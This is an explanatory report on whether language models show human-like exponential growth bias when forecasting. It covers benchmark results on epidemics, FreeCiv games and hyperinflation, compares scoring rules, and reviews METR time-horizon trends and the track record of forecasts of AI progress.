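More reasoning did not reliably reduce any model's biases. The reasoning models were slightly more biased than the others, by 0.03 on average, but this could easily be chance. Anchoring was the only bias in the human direction, with an average score of 0.16. Framing averaged −0.34, so it affected the models in the opposite way to people. Loss aversion, escalation of commitment and confirmation bias were also reversed in all seven models, although five questions per bias were too few to establish this firmly. These reversals matter more than the finding about reasoning for the argument that models inherit human errors. If most well-known human biases are absent or reversed in recent models, it is risky to assume that exponential growth bias has survived.

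The models also reasoned much less than the limits allowed. With up to 8,192 tokens available, Claude Haiku 4.5 used about 620 on average. With reasoning switched on, GPT-5.1 used just under 120 whatever the limit. DeepSeek-R1 and a Qwen model, whose reasoning could not be switched off, used well over 1,000 at every setting. The study therefore shows the effect of moderate amounts of reasoning, but can't rule out that much longer reasoning would help.

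Instructions may reduce models' biases more than extra reasoning does. Telling a model to repeat the numbers in the question before answering reduced anchoring on all five questions that tested for it, but only by 0.015 on average, and the result fell just short of statistical significance. Bini and colleagues found that prompting models to make rational decisions reduced their biases.

Reasoning still helps with compound interest because a model can solve a stated-rate problem step by step, and each step can be checked. Kraishan's business decisions have no such procedure, so a model can write several hundred words about them without addressing the source of its bias.

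### When nobody states a rate

ChatGPT-4 got a perfect score on puzzles in which the doubling is stated explicitly. Credit card agreements also state the rates, but the model has to find the right one and work out whether interest compounds. Even the best models answered questions about these agreements incorrectly about a fifth of the time. The two tests differ in too many ways for a strict comparison, but most of the errors on the credit card questions were about which rule to use, and forecasting tasks don't specify the rule at all.

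Suppose a company's revenue rose from $8 million to $10 million last year, and someone asks a model what it will be in ten years. If revenue keeps rising by $2 million a year, it will reach $30 million. If it keeps growing by 25% a year, it will reach $93 million. A current model can easily do both calculations, but we can't tell from that which one it will choose, or whether it will expect the growth to end before the ten years are up.

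## How language models continue a growing series of numbers

Language models that see only past values don't forecast growth as the simple argument predicts. When growth stops suddenly, more capable models have often overshot the outcome by more than weaker ones. But in the largest test on real epidemics, most forecasts were too low.

### Number series written as text

Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Zero-Shot Time Series Forecasters*, treated forecasting as text completion. They wrote each series as a string of digits, with commas between the values, and had GPT-3 or Meta's LLaMA-2 continue it. They generated about 20 continuations per series and used the median as the forecast and the spread as a measure of uncertainty. Neither model had been trained specifically for forecasting, but both matched or beat many statistical methods designed for it.

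To continue a growing series, a model must produce numbers larger than any in its input. Gruver and colleagues therefore scaled each series so that a few of the input values had an extra digit, which gave the model examples of numbers getting longer.

Gruver and colleagues also tested GPT-3 on artificial series with simple rules, showing it 140 values of each. It continued most patterns better than standard methods did, but had more trouble with exponential growth and combinations of patterns. A model can continue a straight line by adding the same amount at each step, but to continue exponential growth it has to multiply without writing down intermediate results. Gruver and colleagues suspect that being unable to write down such results explains the trouble with combined patterns, and it probably affects exponential growth too. The resulting arithmetic errors can make a forecast either too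 high or too low.

Among models without post-training, those that did better on a general knowledge test also made better forecasts. But chat versions of LLaMA-2 typically forecast worse than the versions without post-training, and GPT-4 did worse than GPT-3 on noisy real data.

### Forecasts of a strategy game

In May 2026, Merrill and colleagues reported that more capable models can be worse at forecasting quantities that grow quickly. They tested 29 models, from GPT-3.5 to Claude Opus 4.6, and measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one number. They calculated the rank correlation between capability and accuracy, which ranges from −1, where the more capable of any two models is always less accurate, to +1, where it is always more accurate.

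Their benchmark uses FreeCiv, a game in which civilisations build cities, trade and fight wars, with the computer playing every side. The researchers stop each game at turn 60, give a language model a written report, and ask it for five quantiles of a future value, such as the gold in a civilisation's treasury up to 210 turns later.

In one game, the Afghani treasury rose from 104 gold at turn 30 to 279 at turn 60. By turn 270, it would hold about 279,000 gold if it kept growing by the same percentage every 30 turns, or about 1,500 if it kept growing by the same amount. Wars and other shocks make the higher figure very unlikely. In 91% of the games, treasuries ended up more than 40% below their peak.

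More capable models made better forecasts 30 turns ahead (a correlation of +0.67) but worse ones 210 turns ahead (−0.42). The reversal was strongest for the treasury (−0.46) and weak for population (−0.12) and the number of cities (−0.10). For the number of technologies, which cannot fall, more capable models were slightly better even at 210 turns (+0.22).

Most of the reversal came from p90, the value that the outcome should exceed only 10% of the time. More capable models set it higher. For the four quantities that often fall, the correlation between capability and the accuracy of p90 fell from +0.78 at 30 turns to −0.57 at 210 turns, while the correlation for p10 hardly changed. The more capable models therefore allowed for much more growth but not for deeper crashes.

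Models overshot on treasuries. In a June 2026 paper on the benchmark, Lee and colleagues reported that about half of the treasury outcomes at the longest horizons fell below the models' 10th-percentile forecasts, when only a tenth should have.

### Epidemics, house prices and hyperinflation

Merrill and colleagues used the 50 artificial epidemics described at the start to find out what causes the reversal. Models saw only the first 60 steps, without labels. The intervention started at a random point between steps 70 and 149 and cut transmission by 30% to 70%. More capable models made worse forecasts, with a correlation of −0.62.

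More capable models did better on comparison series that rose in a straight line and then dropped in a similar way (+0.61), and they also did better when the drop was permanent (+0.70). A crash therefore puts more capable models at a disadvantage only when the series grows in a way that leads to enormous numbers if extended.

The epidemics would have stopped growing even without the intervention, because the simulated populations had between 100,000 and a million people. With every setting in the middle of its range, new infections in the paper's equations peak within ten steps of the last visible value, before the earliest intervention. A forecaster who knew the numbers were infections would have had good reason to expect a peak.

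The same pattern appeared in several sets of real data, which the models again saw as numbers without labels.

| Series | Forecast horizon | Correlation between capability and accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial epidemics | up to 210 steps | −0.62 |
| Straight-line growth with a drop | 210 steps | +0.61 |
| COVID-19 cases in 60 countries | 30 to 210 days | −0.54 |
| House prices in 19 US cities, from December 2005 | 36 months | −0.67 |
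| Consumer prices in 12 hyperinflations | 12 to 48 months | −0.59 |
| Measles in US states, 1928–1962 | 2 weeks | +0.64 |
| Measles in US states, 1928–1962 | 20 weeks | −0.41 |
| Influenza in US regions, five recent seasons | all horizons combined | +0.14 |

Merrill and colleagues chose the COVID-19, housing and hyperinflation data because the growth had stopped abruptly. These three datasets show that capable models can fail badly when this happens, but not how often they do. If the researchers had picked only series that kept growing, models with high forecasts would have looked better.

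The measles data are less selective. They include 1,339 outbreaks, each covering one state in one season, from all 35 seasons before a vaccine was introduced. The models received 12 weeks of case counts, starting from the low point in late summer. The correlation at 20 weeks is uncertain, with a 95% interval from −0.69 to −0.03, and it weakens to about −0.2 without three similar models from the company Mistral.

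Influenza is a counterexample. Its correlation of +0.14 could easily be chance, as could the +0.22 for explosive flu epidemics between 1919 and 1951, which only seven models forecast. Merrill and colleagues say flu does not rise steeply enough to produce the effect. These results fit their explanation, but a null result from seven models is weak support for it.

### Two scores with opposite verdicts

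The Brier score measures accuracy on one yes-or-no question, while the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) covers the whole range of outcomes, so the two can rank forecasters differently. In effect, CRPS adds up the Brier scores for every possible threshold, such as 500 measles cases. If a forecaster is certain of a single number, CRPS is the distance between that number and the outcome.

Suppose a state has 100 cases now and will have 1,000 in the forecast week. One forecaster is certain there will be 200, and another is certain there will be 5,000.

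| Measure | Forecast of 200 | Forecast of 5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score for "more than 500 cases" (0 is best, 1 is worst) | 1 | 0 |
| CRPS (lower is better) | 800 | 4,000 |
| θ | 0.70 | −0.70 |

Both forecasts are wrong by a factor of five. The high forecast scores better on the Brier score and the low one scores better on CRPS, while θ shows errors of equal size in opposite directions.

CRPS limits the penalty for undershooting but not for overshooting. If the outcome is 100, even a forecast of zero misses by only 100, while a forecast of 10,000 misses by 9,900.

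Merrill and colleagues showed that the choice of score reverses their result. They took the models' quantile forecasts for the four FreeCiv quantities that often fall, and calculated the probability each forecast gave to an outcome above the median. On these same forecasts, more capable models had better Brier scores (a correlation of +0.50) but worse CRPS (−0.51). For measles at 16 weeks, they tried nine thresholds, from low to high. More capable models had better Brier scores at every threshold (+0.28 to +0.55) but worse CRPS (−0.40).

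The researchers recommend that tests of forecasting use CRPS or a range of high thresholds. A hospital planning for an epidemic needs to know how many patients might come, and it would learn little about that from the answer to a single yes-or-no question. But CRPS is a poor guide to whether a forecaster understands growth. Merrill and colleagues measured errors in raw units, or for hyperinflation in units scaled to each series. Scoring the logarithms of the values would penalise errors of the same ratio equally, and might well have given a less negative correlation.

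### Larger models and post-training

Models that differ in capability also differ in their training data and developers, among other things. Merrill and colleagues therefore compared four versions of Meta's Llama 3.1, with 70 or 405 billion parameters and with or without post-training. Each version continued plain strings of numbers representing 100 artificial epidemics, using the method of Gruver and colleagues.

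The table shows the CRPS for forecasts 210 steps ahead, in new infections per step. The trimmed mean leaves out the series with the most extreme errors.

| Version | Median | Trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|
| 70 billion, no post-training | 190 | 3,100 |
| 70 billion, post-trained | 230 | 1.1 million |
| 405 billion, no post-training | 680 | 67,000 |
| 405 billion, post-trained | 23,000 | 36 quadrillion |

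No simulated population had more than a million people, so an error in the quadrillions must be an overestimate. The model evidently kept multiplying long after everyone would have been infected. Each number it wrote became part of the series it was continuing, which probably helped sustain the growth.

Larger size and post-training both increased the errors. Post-training increased the error at least tenfold in 41% of the epidemics for the smaller model and in 63% for the larger one. For predictions sixteen steps ahead, post-training did not increase the error that much in any of the epidemics. All four versions did about equally well on series that rose in a straight line without a crash.

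These results are hard to reconcile with a strong inherited bias. A model without post-training has learned only to predict text, and the larger model predicts it better. If models had learned from human text to underestimate growth, the larger model should have produced flatter continuations. Instead, its errors were larger, and some were so large that they must have been overshoots. The experiment doesn't show which part of post-training made the continuations less accurate, because Meta's process combines training to follow instructions, training on human preferences and safety training.

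### Naming the series and reasoning for longer

Models might forecast better if told what the numbers measured. Merrill and colleagues tested this by naming the subject of each series, for example giving the country and start date for COVID-19 data. For COVID-19, the correlation changed from −0.49 to +0.39, so more capable models now tended to make better forecasts. For house prices, it rose by 0.86 and became positive. It became less negative for measles and the artificial epidemics, and did not change for hyperinflation.

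A lack of historical knowledge can't explain the hyperinflation result. When asked what had been happening in each country at the time, four models correctly described the inflationary crisis in 46 of 48 answers. While forecasting Brazilian prices, Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned that a currency reform might stabilise them, but it still followed the trend and gave a median forecast about seven million times too high.

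Warning models that "the current trend may or may not continue" helped less than giving a name. With the warning, the correlation was still −0.60 for COVID-19 and −0.50 for hyperinflation, though the effect weakened for house prices.

In *Elicitation Matters*, Lei and Cooper (2026) found a similar effect with other kinds of series. They gave models a few points on an unknown curve and asked for more. Naming the right type of curve improved the predictions and naming a wrong type made them worse, so the description acted much like prior knowledge. Saying only that the curve was nonlinear barely improved the fit. Even with no data, some models' predictions followed a straight line or moved steadily in one direction. A name such as "COVID-19" may help because it suggests a curve that rises and falls, whereas "hyperinflation" suggests one that keeps rising.

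Most of the experiments outside FreeCiv used minimal reasoning, but longer reasoning would probably not have removed the effect. In FreeCiv, models ran with their default settings. Among the 11 that reasoned by default, the correlation at 210 turns was −0.56, compared with −0.42 for all models, though this difference is uncertain with so few models.

Merrill and colleagues also repeated part of the measles test with extended reasoning for three models, Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1. Average errors at 16 weeks were 520 to 628 cases, and extended reasoning changed them by 4 to 22 cases. GPT-5.1 improved more at 8 and 12 weeks, by about 44 cases. So extended reasoning did not cause the overshoot in these models, and it did little to reduce their errors. The models could not write and run programs in any of these experiments, though a forecaster could use a program to simulate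 an epidemic instead of extending a curve.

### Forecasts that are mostly too low

Most of the measles forecasts were too low, even though the results seem to show capable models overestimating epidemics. In an appendix, Merrill and colleagues report that at 16 weeks only 10% of outcomes fell below the median forecast, when half should have, and only 21% fell below the 90th-percentile forecast, when 90% should have. They also found that outcomes fell below the 90th-percentile forecast more often for the more capable models, so those models' upper forecasts were better calibrated.

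More capable models could have worse average errors because a few of their forecasts were far too high. Five models had an average CRPS above 100,000 cases at 20 weeks, while some of the best averaged around 400 at 16 weeks. One forecast of several million cases can outweigh hundreds of forecasts that are a few hundred cases too low.

In November 2026, the same research group focused its account on the low forecasts. Lee and colleagues checked how often outcomes exceeded the 75th percentile of the forecasts (p75), which should happen at most 25% of the time.

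| Measles horizon | Outcomes above p75 | FreeCiv horizon | Outcomes above p75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 60% | 30 turns | 59% |
| 4 weeks | 69% | 60 turns | 69% |
| 8 weeks | 81% | 90 turns | 62% |
| 12 weeks | 85% | 120 turns | 61% |
| 20 weeks | 82% | 150 turns | 56% |

All 28 models set the 75th percentile (p75) too low for measles at 20 weeks. Labelling the data did not help. In a smaller set of matching forecasts, outcomes exceeded p75 in 86% of cases without a label and 92% with one. The label may have made models more cautious, which would reduce the rare, enormous overestimates but make the ordinary underestimates more common.

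The researchers selected the measles data in a way that exaggerates the undershoot. They kept only outbreaks that reached at least 50 cases a week, and they started every forecast before the peak. The 12 weeks of rising numbers given to a model could not show whether an outbreak of that size would follow. Forecasts that allowed for cases leveling off would therefore be too low on this sample, even if they were right on average across all rises. The human estimates based on four countries with major COVID-19 outbreaks have the same weakness.

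The FreeCiv games don't have this problem, but much of what the models forecast in them isn't exponential. Outcomes exceeded the models' p75 too often for eight of nine kinds of question, including how many cities a civilisation would capture and how many technologies it would know. Lee and colleagues note that most quantities grew strongly after turn 60. A simple method that added the average change from other games to the current value beat every model by a wide margin, though it had the advantage of using the later course of those games. Still, the models expected too little change in general, not just in quantities that compound.

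The newer benchmark also failed to reproduce the finding that more capable models make worse FreeCiv forecasts. More capable models made better forecasts at every horizon, with an overall correlation of +0.59. Unlike the earlier test, the newer benchmark included stronger models, compared forecasts with 1,000 continuations of each game, and left out questions about treasury values, where crashes had been most common. The effect that Merrill and colleagues found may therefore depend on which quantities a test includes.

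### Epidemic forecasts with more information

Models that forecast epidemics in practice would normally be given more than a list of unlabelled numbers. Lee and colleagues tested conditions closer to this using Starsim, a program that simulates how a disease spreads from person to person. They simulated four regions of 5,000 people each, in which an infected person at first infected between 1.8 and 3.9 others on average. The language models received the disease's parameters and the number of infections up to day 20, and forecast new infections up to day 40 or 60.

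More capable models did better here (+0.75), even though the epidemics grew quickly and then ran out of people to infect. The report gave models the information they needed to foresee the end of the growth. The models also seemed to understand interventions. When the researchers added that some people would be vaccinated on day 21, all 23 models with complete answers beat a forecast that ignored the vaccine.

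But only 7 of the 24 models beat a forecast from the standard equations for an epidemic when nobody was vaccinated. Those equations used only numbers from the same report. The models had little room to reason, and a model with access to code could have solved the equations itself.

Other recent work adapts language models to epidemics instead of asking a general chatbot. *Human Mobility in Epidemic Modeling* (2025) describes PandemicLLM, which turns epidemic data into text and predicts the category of the future trend in hospitalisations. Predicting a category avoids absurdly large numbers, but, like a yes-or-no question, it can't show whether a model forecasts threefold or thirtyfold growth.

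*T-LLM* (2026) trains a language model on one disease, influenza or COVID-19, and tests it on another, with forecasts 7 to 28 steps ahead. It reports that a little training on time series is enough for useful forecasts of a disease the model has not seen. *EpiGuard* (2026) forecasts official data from China and the United States four weeks ahead, and compares a specialised system with general models such as DeepSeek V4 Flash. One of its two error measures squares each error, so it penalises large overshoots even more than CRPS does.

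Forecasts a few weeks ahead probably avoid the worst failures. More capable models forecast measles better than less capable ones at two weeks, and this advantage disappeared only at around eight weeks. Success over a few weeks is therefore little evidence of how well models forecast several doublings ahead.

### The human bias or a missed break

If a model's forecast is too high because growth stopped, that doesn't show that the model tends to overestimate exponential growth. Suppose a series is growing by 10% per step and a forecaster has to predict its value 210 steps later.

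| Forecaster | Expected growth |
|---|---|
| Continues the growth correctly (θ = 0) | 490 million-fold |
| Has the θ of Levy and Tasoff's median participant (0.31) | about 1 million-fold |
| Ignores compounding | 22-fold |

In a population of a million, the first two forecasts are far too high, even though the second comes from someone with a typical human bias. The forecaster who ignores compounding has the strongest bias but probably the best score.

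This helps explain the negative correlations in the artificial epidemics. More capable models seem to recognise the growth and extend it more fully, which worsens their scores on the test. If so, their θ is closer to zero than that of weaker models when measured against the trend, although it may be very negative when measured against the outcome. The measles data are consistent with this, because the more capable models' p90 was too low less often.

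While growth lasts, θ would probably still be positive for the average model. At a horizon of only two weeks, when few outbreaks would have peaked, measles outcomes exceeded p75 in 60% of cases. More capable models were more accurate at that horizon, so their undershoot may be smaller. These are guesses, because a low p75 could also come from uncertainty about whether the rise would continue. To calculate θ against the trend, researchers would need to compare each forecast with the growth in the values given to the model.

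A more direct test of exponential growth bias would use series that grow exponentially and never break. Merrill and colleagues left such series out because they were studying why capable models do worse and did not expect these series to help explain it. If models continued them correctly, the overshoots would come entirely from failing to foresee breaks. If models fell short, they would have two separate problems, underestimating growth and failing to foresee breaks, which partly cancel out when growth ends.

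The evidence so far favours a separate failure to allow for breaks in a trend. Models' knowledge of the hyperinflations did not lower their forecasts enough. Yet models generally treat disruptions as possible. When Lee and colleagues asked directly about rare events in FreeCiv, such as the elimination of a civilisation, the models' average probabilities ranged from 13% to 34%, although the events happened in only about 2% of the continuations. The researchers had chosen these events because they were rare, so some overestimation was likely. Even so, a model can give a crash a substantial probability when asked about it directly but leave it out of a quantile forecast.

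Nobody has given people the same series under the same conditions as the models, so a close comparison with human error isn't possible yet. Lee and colleagues gave some of the FreeCiv questions to ten people, whose combined forecasts were about as good as assigning equal probability to every answer option. The researchers treated this as a check that people could do the task at all.

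## Whether people have underestimated AI progress

Since 2021, forecasters have underestimated AI progress more often than they have overestimated it. Exponential growth bias probably explains only a small part of this. Several forecasters calculated compound growth correctly but still guessed too low, because growth sped up or a new method appeared that earlier trends didn't reflect. AI progress looks exponential on some measures and linear on others, and models that do very well on tests can be far less capable in ordinary work.

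### Which measures can grow exponentially

A percentage score can't grow exponentially for long, because a model that answers 60% of a test's questions can never double its score. Scores tend to follow an S-curve, rising slowly at first, then steeply, then slowly again near 100%. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the curve as

score = σ(α · (C − D))

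where C is the model's capability, D is the difficulty of the test (or benchmark), and α sets how quickly the score rises with capability. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into one between 0 and 1.

Under this formula, the same gain in capability raises the score by different amounts depending on where it starts. A gain that lifts a score from 2% to 4% would also lift one from 10% to 18%, from 50% to 67% or from 90% to 95%. While scores are low, steady progress makes them grow almost exponentially, so a forecaster who expects constant gains in percentage points will underestimate them. Once scores are high, expecting them to keep doubling means predicting scores above 100%.

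Other measures have no ceiling, such as AI companies' revenue or the computing power and money used to train a model. The cost of reaching a fixed score can fall exponentially, halving repeatedly without reaching zero.

The choice of measure can also decide whether progress looks exponential. Ho and colleagues combined 38 benchmarks into one capability scale, the approach behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best models rose on it in a roughly straight line, by 0.55 units a year. The researchers then related the scale to the time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete:

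time horizon = e^(3.69·C − 4.58)

A gain of 0.55 units multiplies the time horizon by about 7.6, so linear growth in units is exponential growth in the time horizon.

### METR's time horizon

The time horizon is the main evidence that AI progress is exponential. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced it at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. They assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and timed skilled people on most of them. The tasks took people between a second and 30 hours. For each model, the researchers then fitted a curve to its successes and failures:

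probability of success = σ(β · (ln h − ln t))

Here t is the time a person needs to complete a task, and β sets how quickly the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon h is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. It measures how difficult the tasks are, not how long the model works.

The time horizon was two seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, and 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025. Across 12 leading models, it doubled every 207 days (95% confidence interval: 166 to 240 days), which is 3.4-fold growth per year.

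METR also tried other curves, and reports in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that an exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which would reach infinity at a finite date. METR rejected an S-curve because it saw no slowdown. The early part of an S-curve looks exponential, so without a slowdown in the data, small changes in the measurements can greatly change the estimated ceiling.

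The fit is based on self-contained tasks that a computer can grade. Kwa and colleagues found that models did worse on "messier" tasks, such as those in a changing environment, but improved on them at a similar rate. Requiring 80% success made time horizons four to six times shorter but left the doubling time almost unchanged, at 204 days. METR has also started to run out of difficult tasks, and in May 2026 it warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable.

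### The argument for a plateau

In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that METR's data supported a plateau about as well as continued exponential growth. They fitted an S-curve to the time horizons of 15 leading models and found that growth had stopped accelerating on 6 June 2025. On this curve, recent progress looks roughly linear and is about to slow. The S-curve's mean squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential.

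That comparison favours the S-curve because Ge and colleagues minimised errors in the time horizon itself, while METR fitted its logarithm. A 10% error on a two-hour time horizon is 12 minutes, which is 360 times GPT-2's entire time horizon, so Ge and colleagues' fit depends almost entirely on the newest models. They acknowledge that the two curves are not directly comparable.

New models soon passed the plateau. An S-curve of this kind is at half its ceiling when growth stops accelerating. The best models had time horizons of about two hours in mid-2025, so if growth stopped accelerating then, the ceiling would be roughly four hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) recounts that the longest measured time horizon was about five hours by January 2026. In February, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a confidence interval so wide that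 it ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, but even the lower end was above the four-hour ceiling.

Ge and colleagues did not offer their curve as a rigorous forecast, and their more general argument still holds. They suggest that AI's abilities are the product of several technologies, each with its own S-curve. Written reasoning began improving rapidly just as gains from larger models were slowing, so overall ability kept growing. They prove that a product of evenly spaced S-curves can grow exponentially at first, then more slowly, and level off after the last one. If AI progress works this way, it stays exponential only as long as researchers keep finding new methods.

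### Evidence of acceleration

The doubling time has shortened since METR's first estimate. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Ryan Greenblatt, 2025) puts it at roughly 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in the first part of 2025.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested this more formally, by checking how well eight kinds of curve predicted later data on four measures. Progress had sped up on three of them: the capabilities index, METR's time horizon (on a logarithmic scale) and a mathematics index. Two straight lines described the progress on these three best, one for models that reason in writing and one for models that don't, with the first two to three times as steep as the second. Progress did not speed up on the fourth measure, which gives models no outside tools and only five attempts to submit working code. The three measures on which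 progress sped up mainly cover programming and mathematics, where companies can check answers automatically and train models on the results.

In November 2026, METR reported a further acceleration at Anthropic. Its staff spent eleven weeks examining the company's internal data for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index had been rising 1.9 times as fast, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If the index still relates to time horizons as Ho and colleagues found, the doubling time of those horizons has fallen by almost half. Growth is faster than exponential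 when the doubling time keeps falling.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimated acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method, and drops to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the conclusion. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that, based on public models alone, one could argue that there was a single jump followed by progress at the old rate. The unreleased models in METR's analysis are evidence against this.

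### Tests and ordinary work

All of this concerns tasks with clear answers. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared time horizons from tests with data that OpenAI and Google published on their own staff's use of AI. Naam estimated METR time horizons from models' scores on the capabilities index. At 80% success, these estimates were 33 times as long as the time horizon inside OpenAI and 41 times the one inside Google. Naam's estimate for the best models on 1 September 2026 was 26.7 hours, while the companies' figures work out at about 12 and 9 minutes.

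Part of the gap may come from how people measure task length. METR uses the time a skilled newcomer needs, and Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as a project's own maintainers to fix the same problems. If the companies' figures refer to employees who know the code, they would count the same task as much shorter. An 80% threshold is also strict for real work. If more than one assignment in five is impossible for reasons unrelated to its length, no model can reach 80% at any length. In an addendum, Naam responds to an objection about impossible tasks.

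A large gap is compatible with exponential growth. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so at METR's original rate the time horizon on ordinary work would be nearly three years behind the one on tests and growing just as fast. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal time horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations implied. This is stronger evidence against exponential growth than the gap is, but it covers only four months at one company and conflicts with Kwa and colleagues' finding that models improved at similar rates on messy and tidy tasks.

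METR's newest tests also found that results differed by type of task. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the time horizon in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some abilities were still improving exponentially. Models did worse on tasks that needed judgment. When METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, its staff considered none of the designs useful.

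AI progress has therefore been exponential on programming and similar tasks, with a doubling time that has been getting shorter. There is too little data to tell whether progress is also exponential on work without clear answers.

### Early forecasts

The first well-documented underestimates were large. In mid-2021, the machine learning professor Jacob Steinhardt ran a contest in which superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests, predicted June 2022 scores on two benchmarks: MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions from many subjects, and MATH, which has problems from school mathematics competitions. According to the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, the forecasters expected 13% on MATH and thought a score above 20% extremely unlikely. The best model scored 50%. Steinhardt had expected an even lower MATH score than the forecasters did. A year later, Steinhardt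 forecast both benchmarks again and did well, with one result slightly below the median forecast and the other somewhat above it.

In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, superforecasters and experts predicted how much the most expensive training run would cost in 2030. Both groups' forecasts fell between about $100 million and $180 million. A newsletter writer expected costs to pass $1 billion by 2025. Nobody can grade the tournament forecasts before 2030, but they are probably far too low.

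Surveys of AI researchers show a more mixed pattern. In 2016, researchers underestimated progress in language abilities but overestimated progress in robotics and game-playing. In mid-2022, they thought it would be years before AI could write a high-school history essay, but ChatGPT could do so within months.

### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

The best recent record is a survey in which 421 people forecast AI progress during 2025. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, reviewed the results, and the table compares them with those of Steinhardt's contest. Percentage scores cannot exceed 100, so for them θ is calculated from the odds, score/(100 − score). Steady progress multiplies these odds by a constant factor under Ho and colleagues' formula.

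| Measure and date | Start | Forecast | Outcome | θ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, June 2022 | 44% | 57% | 68% | 0.47 |
| MATH, June 2022 | 7% | 13% | 50% | 0.73 |
| Cybench (cybersecurity), end of 2025 | 35% | 62% | 82% | 0.48 |
| OSWorld (computer use), end of 2025 | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 0.27 |
| FrontierMath (difficult mathematics), end of 2025 | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 0.04 |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming), end of 2025 | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | −1.07 |
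| Revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn | 0.34 |

The starting scores for FrontierMath and SWE-bench Verified are those of o3, which OpenAI announced around the time the survey opened. The median forecast for RE-Bench, a set of machine learning problems, was also almost exactly right. It was 1.1, and the actual score was 1.13.

Revenue surprised forecasters more than benchmarks did. Some forecasters gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the outcome. Only 58% of the ranges for revenue contained it, compared with 70% to 87% for the benchmarks. But forecasters overestimated how many Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem, expecting 2% when only about 0.6% did.

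These forecasters were unusually optimistic about the speed of AI progress. Half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. The organisers had recruited them mainly through social media and an AI newsletter. Their accuracy is therefore weak evidence of what most people expected.

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel collects forecasts from a broader group, made up of experts, superforecasters and the public. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who belongs to the panel, compares some of its forecasts with what happened. He finds that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and that experts did somewhat better but still forecast too little. Most of the panel expected the 80% time horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026, and it did so in April. Superforecasters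 expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies had reached $100 billion by July.

Todd's own forecasts were also too low, though higher than most. Todd expected a FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026, but models reached 40% a year early and 94% by September 2026. More than 1,000 AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 were further off. Their median estimate was that AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics around 2054, but Todd dates the first such solution to September 2026.

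Todd chose these examples after the outcomes were known, and could have given more weight to questions that forecasters did well on. For instance, most forecasters correctly expected AI to have little effect on GDP and employment so far.

### Forecasts that were too high

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, describes AI companies automating their own research and building superhuman AI within a few years. In February 2026, two of its authors graded its predictions for 2025 and found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*). They revised this to about 75% in July. For a quantity that grows exponentially, those figures correspond to a θ of −0.54 and −0.33, so *AI 2027* overestimated growth by about as much as the typical person in many laboratory studies underestimates it.

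The result varied by measure. The scenario predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best model scored 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue was slightly higher than predicted, at about $20 billion instead of $18 billion.

Greenblatt had also seen good arguments that progress would be very fast in 2025, with time horizons possibly reaching eight hours by August. GPT-5, released that month, had a time horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes.

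By November 2026, *AI 2027* and later forecasts by the same team had underestimated AI progress. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took METR's report to mean that AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7, five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive of their model-based forecasts had given under a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

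### Why the forecasts missed

The revenue forecast for 2025 has a θ of 0.34, close to the 0.31 of Levy and Tasoff's median participant, who had neglected compounding. The forecasters instead underestimated how much growth would speed up. They expected revenue to reach 3.4 times the figure in the survey, slightly above the previous year's growth. According to Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, leading AI companies' revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025.

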